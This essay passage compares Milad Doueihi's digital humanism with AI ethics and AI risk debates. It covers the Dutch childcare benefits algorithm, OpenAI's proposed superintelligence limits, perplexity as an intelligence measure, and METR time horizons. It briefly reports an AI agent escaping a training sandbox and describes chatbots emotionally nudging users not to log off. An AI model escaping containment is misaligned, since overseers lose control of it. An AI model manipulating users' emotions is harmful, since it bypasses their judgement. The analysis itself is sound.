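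In January 2017 his Humanum chair held a study day at the Bernardins that came closer to questions of power, but it adds little to the record of his own views. The topic was whether the digital is a "crisis of culture", a phrase taken from the French title of a book by Hannah Arendt. The programme, Labex Obvil's *Le numérique* (2017), opens with an unsigned text expressing concern about public space wasting away under "algorithmic governmentality", roughly government through data and prediction. Doueihi's talk was titled "L'empire en filigrane" ("Empire as a watermark"), which suggests a power that is present but hard to see, though the programme gives only the title. Gras, by then a postdoctoral researcher at his chair, spoke about "machines of taste" and the possibility of a computational ethics.

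In March 2020, UP' Magazine announced two conversations between Doueihi and Gemma Serrano on the digital body. The announcement used Ellul's idea of a "technical wound" and raised the question of whether the body is becoming an interface or a supplier of data, such as location and health records. Doueihi had already described the voice and the skin as interfaces in 2016. The supplier idea is darker, because a sensor can collect data from someone who isn't trying to use the sensor. The second conversation was scheduled for 5 p.m. on 17 March, five hours after France's first Covid lockdown began, so it is unlikely to have gone ahead as planned.

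### What the Bernardins researchers added

Serrano and Graziano Lingua directed the department's research towards some of the decisions that Doueihi had left out. In their 2024 editorial, Lingua and colleagues present this work as following and expanding his intuitions, but the topics are the department's own and include the effects of AI systems on decision-making autonomy and on the rule of law. The first presumably covers cases such as a judge who finds it hard to depart from a machine's recommendation. The second would cover whether the defendant can learn the reasons and contest them. The editorial lists these subjects but doesn't report findings.

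Another line of research examines how affective computing, which builds systems that detect or imitate emotion, can be used to predict and manipulate behaviour. The Bernardins team also carried out a study with a CNRS research chair at LISN, a computer science laboratory at Université Paris-Saclay, which led to a conference on "linguistic and affective nudge" by chatbots and conversational robots. A nudge steers a choice without removing any of the options. A chatbot might do this through wording, or by telling a user who wants to log off that it will miss her. LISN's notice describes the conference theme but gives no results, so it isn't evidence of how well such nudges work.

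The idea is still more precise than anything Doueihi says about personal autonomy. The user who stays to comfort the chatbot still has all her options and can see how to leave. If her autonomy has suffered, it is because someone designed an emotional appeal to bypass her judgement.

The team also makes Doueihi's call to "negotiate" somewhat more concrete. Lingua and colleagues summarise a paper in which Serrano, Francesco Striano and Steven Umbrello propose a bottom-up ethics. It would begin with dialogue among the people affected to find out what they value, whereas the Vienna Manifesto starts from principles. In the same issue, Maurizio Ferraris, another speaker at the 2017 study day, argues that putting values into an algorithm won't make it a moral agent. He wants humanists to help design reasonable uses of technology, which is close to Doueihi's advice not to abandon computation.

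### From memory to expression

Doueihi's interviews with Gras, the music festival, the Geneva newspaper and *L'Humanité Dimanche* all predate ChatGPT, so they don't deal with machines that write for people. Anne Alombert starts with those machines in *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective*, published in February 2025, and goes back to Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which the god Theuth offers writing to King Thamus as a remedy for memory. Thamus replies that people who rely on written texts will stop exercising their memories and will repeat what they haven't understood.

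Alombert argues that writing moved memory outside the person and that generative AI now does the same with expression. When people express themselves, they draw on their experience and imagine someone they are addressing, which makes each voice unique. A language model instead calculates probable sequences of words from past texts. If people let it write for them, they may lose the ability to express themselves, and culture may lose the unusual expressions that renew it. She expects the effect to grow as models train on text produced by other models.

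Her worry about memory seems to be the opposite of Doueihi's. Doueihi is afraid that machines cannot forget, whereas Thamus fears that people will stop remembering. The two worries are compatible, because people have less reason to exercise their memories when a machine holds the record. Both writers also think culture renews itself because people don't reproduce the past exactly.

Alombert goes too far when she says that these systems eliminate all novelty. A model calculates what is likely given a particular prompt, and a series of likely steps can add up to a text or a proof that nobody has written before. Her concern about uniformity is stronger, because it depends on how many people use the same few systems. Doueihi raised a version of it in the festival interview, where he contrasted today's "rarity of platforms" with older, more dispersed ways of preserving knowledge, which left room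 for local autonomy and variation.

Doueihi and Alombert disagree more seriously about how to talk about machines. Alombert follows Simondon in objecting to treating machines as separate and autonomous, because people design, produce and use them. She also quotes the philosopher Georges Canguilhem, who said in 1980 that talk of artificial brains helps to hide the decision-makers behind the machine's anonymity. Doueihi's term "cultural being" is open to the same complaint, because a company can more easily disown an algorithm that supposedly has its own dynamic. He has a partial defence, since he insists that the technical side of the digital serves economic interests and needs watching, but he rarely says whose interests it serves.

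Alombert is more specific about remedies. She praises Wikipedia, whose editorial model Doueihi distrusts, because its contributors argue over articles in public under shared rules. She also describes Tournesol, a platform where people rate videos on criteria such as reliability and the importance of the subject. Its recommendation algorithm uses these ratings instead of viewing figures. Tournesol gives people a practical way to take part in computation without learning to program, although its recommendations will reflect the judgement of those who choose to rate videos.

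## How do his views compare with English-language AI ethics and AI risk debates?

The closest documented comparison is between two kinds of "digital humanism" that developed separately. Lingua and colleagues trace one to Doueihi's philological study of digital culture and the other mainly to the German philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin. In *Digitaler Humanismus* (2018), Nida-Rümelin and Nathalie Weidenfeld set out an ethics for the age of artificial intelligence that draws on Enlightenment values such as human dignity and independent judgement.

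Hannes Werthner helped make the German discussion international with a workshop in Vienna in 2019. The workshop produced the Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism, which calls on every part of society to bring democracy, inclusion and human rights into technology policy and design. Much of the writing around the manifesto is in English, and the manifesto shares many aims with AI ethics.

Lingua and colleagues say this discussion does not stem directly from Doueihi's work, though the two share some themes. All four editors belong to the Bernardins department, and two of them direct it, so they have some interest in presenting his work as a separate tradition. But their distinction fits what Doueihi wrote. A supporter of the manifesto would probably begin examining a social network by asking whether the network's design respects users' rights and who oversees it, whereas Doueihi starts with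 what the word "friend" has come to mean there.

The editorial summarises a paper by Giacomo Pezzano, who distinguishes two kinds of digital humanism. The "extroverted" kind is concerned with how technologies change the world and how to make them more humane, while the "introverted" kind is concerned with how technologies change us. Doueihi fits the introverted description better, although the editorial doesn't classify him this way.

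The two approaches could still work together. In *What Humanism for the Digital Age?*, De Cesaris announces a talk by Francesco Striano, one of the four editors, on how the goals of the Bernardins and Vienna frameworks might converge. They could plausibly start with privacy, because lawmakers who want to protect what people regard as private need to know what that is, and Doueihi thought it varied a great deal between countries.

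The English-language debate about AI risk seems closer to the Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism than to Doueihi's views. Lingua and colleagues list Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, a book about keeping AI systems under control, among the works that the manifesto's values could have inspired. The book and the manifesto came out in the same year, so a shared outlook is more likely than influence.

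It is unclear whether Doueihi has commented on recent AI. A single French-language web search for his views on generative AI found nothing by him. The search did not cover superintelligence or AI regulation, and no statement by him on either has turned up. Applying his ideas to recent cases therefore means extrapolating from books and interviews at least nine years old, and he might reject the conclusions.

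### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

AI ethics often works from principles. The Rome Call for AI Ethics, which the Pontifical Academy for Life, Microsoft, IBM and others signed in February 2020, lists six, including impartiality, transparency and responsibility. In a case like the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, these principles lead to questions about bias, explanation and appeal.

The Dutch tax authorities used an algorithm to create risk profiles of childcare benefit applicants, to catch inaccurate or fraudulent applications early. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines*, nationality was one of the risk factors. The authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud, most of them from low-income families, and people from ethnic minorities suffered disproportionately. These findings come from Amnesty's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal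 an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), which also reports that the scandal brought down the Dutch government.

That press release attributes the false accusations to the algorithm. Amnesty International's FAQ on the same investigation, *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), is more careful. It describes the risk model as a small but important part of the scandal, so the algorithm can't be solely to blame.

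The question about bias is the easiest to answer. If two parents submit identical forms and the model gives one of them a higher score because of her nationality, she is more likely to face an investigation for a reason unrelated to her form. Amnesty also describes the model as self-learning, and such models can make a bias worse. Suppose two groups are the same size and 5% of applications from each contain errors. Officials check 1,000 applications from the first group and 100 from the second, and find 50 errors in the first and 5 in the second. A model that learns from the number of errors found, and ignores the number of checks, will rate the first group as ten times riskier. Officials will then check that group even more. Amnesty's finding about nationality doesn't depend on this hypothetical example.

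The question about explanation is whether a flagged parent can learn what raised her score. Self-learning makes this harder because no official chose each weighting, so no official can state the reason for it. The question about appeal is whether she can then get someone to reverse the decision and repair the damage. In *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines*, Koning and Abdul-Aliyeva list demands that correspond to some of these questions. They want a binding ban on using nationality, ethnicity or proxies for them, such as a postcode that partly reveals a person's background, when authorities score people as possible criminals or fraudsters. They also want governments to hold those responsible to account and give victims an effective remedy.

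Doueihi's approach suggests a different question, about how the system represented applicants. He doesn't discuss the Dutch case in the sources found, so this applies his method rather than reporting his view. Amnesty describes the model as assessing the risk of "inaccuracy and/or fraud", so a single score covered both a mother who misremembered her son's hours in daycare and someone who lied about having a child. Doueihi traces how words change meaning when they enter digital systems, and he objected to people reading an intention into an archived trace. "Fraud" suits this kind of analysis because the word normally implies an intention, which the form doesn't record.

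Doueihi's approach makes it hard to avoid asking what the score was meant to measure, as well as whether it was biased. Suppose the authorities had removed nationality and every proxy for it, and the model had then been wrong equally often about every group. It would pass many tests for bias, but it could still lead officials to treat honest mistakes as signs of fraud. An AI ethics researcher could ask the same question and reach the same conclusion without Doueihi's approach.

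His approach misses at least as much. Someone who asks how digital systems change "the human" can easily overlook that this system harmed some humans far more than others, which is the centre of Amnesty's case. His approach also doesn't show a parent how to clear her name or get her money back. And the algorithm may not have caused the redefinition, since officials can treat claimants as suspects without a computer. Testing that would require comparing how the same office treated applicants before and after it introduced the model.

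### Whose autonomy is at stake?

AI risk research deals with severe harm from advanced AI, including the possibility that people lose control of it. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) may become relative to people. They write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that "we must preserve individual agency, freedom, and humanity's control over its own future".

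When Doueihi discusses human autonomy, he is concerned with the person using a recommendation engine. The limits that Altman and Brockman propose are aimed mainly at preventing a laboratory from losing control of a powerful AI system. Either problem can occur without the other. A recommendation engine far below those limits can steer what someone reads and buys while humanity as a whole stays in charge, and a laboratory could lose control of a powerful system even if every user had full control over her own profile.

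Doueihi's remark about the autonomy "of a piece of software" sounds closer to AI risk than it is, because an algorithm that is autonomous in his sense need not pursue anything. Current AI agents, by contrast, can choose their own steps towards a goal. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, which is meant to isolate it from other systems.

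The harms differ in how easily people could undo them. Doueihi worries that people will slowly become more uniform and predictable, which later generations might reverse, whereas losing the ability to correct or shut down a powerful AI system might be permanent. A historian can therefore watch a culture for a decade before describing what happened to it, but someone who fears a permanent loss of control has to act on incomplete evidence.

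The two concerns would overlap if people lost control gradually, handing over one decision after another for convenience. No single step would have to look dangerous. Doueihi's interest in how habits change would be useful for thinking about this kind of loss, probably more so than for thinking about an AI suddenly escaping control.

Their remedies also depend on different people. Doueihi asks the public to take part in computation rather than withdraw from it, though he also hopes that some ways of disconnecting will survive. Altman and Brockman want laboratories to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Learning to program doesn't let a member of the public inspect a company's private model, and disconnecting doesn't protect anyone if that model damages a power grid. Doueihi's remedy could help indirectly if it produced more people outside the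 laboratories who could judge the laboratories' claims.

Neither proposal gives much detail about who decides. Doueihi doesn't say whom people should negotiate their autonomy with. Constantin notes that OpenAI's post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories comply, or what would happen to one that didn't. The post leaves society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence but doesn't describe a procedure for doing so.

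### Can prediction serve as a measure of intelligence?

A limit on capability needs a measure, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, its average loss is

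L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

and its perplexity is e to the power L. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely options. Lower is better.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, made the case for this measure a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that the techniques in modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. He treats compressing and predicting as equivalent, and links to Claude Shannon's source coding theorem. A good predictor makes it possible to use short codes for likely tokens. A token with a probability of 1/2 needs about one bit, and one with a probability of 1/4 needs about two, so better predictions make the stored text shorter.

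Doueihi's historical question applies here because Shannon is one of the four founders whose assumptions about intelligence he wanted to trace. Shannon's theorem is about how compactly someone can encode messages. It doesn't imply that a better compressor is more intelligent; that claim needs a separate argument. Someone following Doueihi could ask when researchers began to infer intelligence from compression, and what they left out.

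The main omission is already well known, and people found it without historical research. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replies in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomes the idea of shared measures and publishes Anthropic's own figures, but points out that this loss describes a model only as it is after pretraining, the stage at which it learns to predict text. Laboratories then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers and actions, to teach it to write code and solve scientific problems. Kaplan argues that loss misses much of what makes models capable because it doesn't measure what they gain at this stage.

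*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. A limit based on perplexity alone would have treated the two models as nearly equal. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) finds a similar pattern over a longer period, with little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

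In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. He studied reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the frontier of the whole group, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the same were true of the leading laboratories' models, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would be, particularly if a cap pushed every laboratory to focus on the later stages of training. Kaplan also worries about that incentive.

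Comparisons between laboratories are also difficult because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give the same word a probability of 1/8. One treats the word as a single token, so its perplexity on that word is 8. The other splits it into three tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, so its perplexity is 2, although it predicted the word no better. Measuring loss per character would give both models the same score in this example, but differences in training data would remain.

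The capability scores of 127 and 149 probably come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. An undated post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, compares this index to IQ. The size of a step on such a scale depends on modelling assumptions, so going from 115 to 130 need not be the same improvement as going from 85 to 100. If the scores do come from this index, they rank o3 as the stronger model but don't measure how much more intelligent it is in any absolute sense.

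None of this shows that perplexity is useless. Kaplan describes loss as an excellent research tool, and *Don't Worry About the Vase* calls for every laboratory to publish its scores. Pachocki's claim that compression drives progress is empirical, so tracing it back to Shannon can't refute it. Doueihi's question is more useful for deciding what role perplexity should have. A researcher can quickly drop a poor measure, but once laboratories have agreed on a limit based on it, the measure's underlying assumption is much harder to change.

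Doueihi's view of the human raises a further problem, which the critics of perplexity don't address in these exchanges. Altman and Brockman want to limit AI relative to people, and would loosen the limits as human abilities grow. Doueihi thinks digital technology changes what people are. If he is right, someone has to decide whether to compare AI with a person working alone or a person using AI. If human ability includes what a mathematician can do only with a strong AI assistant, then better AI raises the human baseline and loosens the limit on AI. Comparing AI with unaided people would avoid this circularity, though fewer and fewer people may work that way. This is an inference from Doueihi's ideas, but it seems to be a gap in the proposal.

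### Does the danger depend on intelligence?

Doubts about the word "intelligence" make little difference to dangers that depend only on what a system can do. An agent that can break into a hospital's network is dangerous whether or not it understands what a hospital is. Doueihi's argument that computers reach the brain's results without the brain's language, even if correct, would not reduce that danger.

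The evaluation organisation METR measures AI capability mostly without using the word "intelligence". It gives AI models tasks, many of them in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. METR's original plot showed time horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. In the November update, METR adds tasks that would take people far longer and finds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

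A long time horizon doesn't mean a model can do anything a person can do in the same time. Newsroom America also reports that models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR had models score philosophical arguments, they did worse than people. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such tasks because a computer can't easily check the answer.

Doueihi's scepticism is more relevant to forecasting. Rapid progress in coding is good evidence that judgement will soon follow if "intelligence" names one general ability, but weaker evidence if the word covers many abilities that happen to go together in people. In the second case, each ability needs its own test. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, is similarly limited as a guide to particular abilities. *Don't Worry About the Vase* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, as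 saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

This uncertainty isn't a reason to relax, because a system needs only the abilities a particular harm requires to cause it. Breaking into a computer network, for example, draws mostly on the kind of work models already do best. A system that is bad at weighing philosophical arguments could be very good at finding security flaws, and its poor judgement might make it more dangerous.
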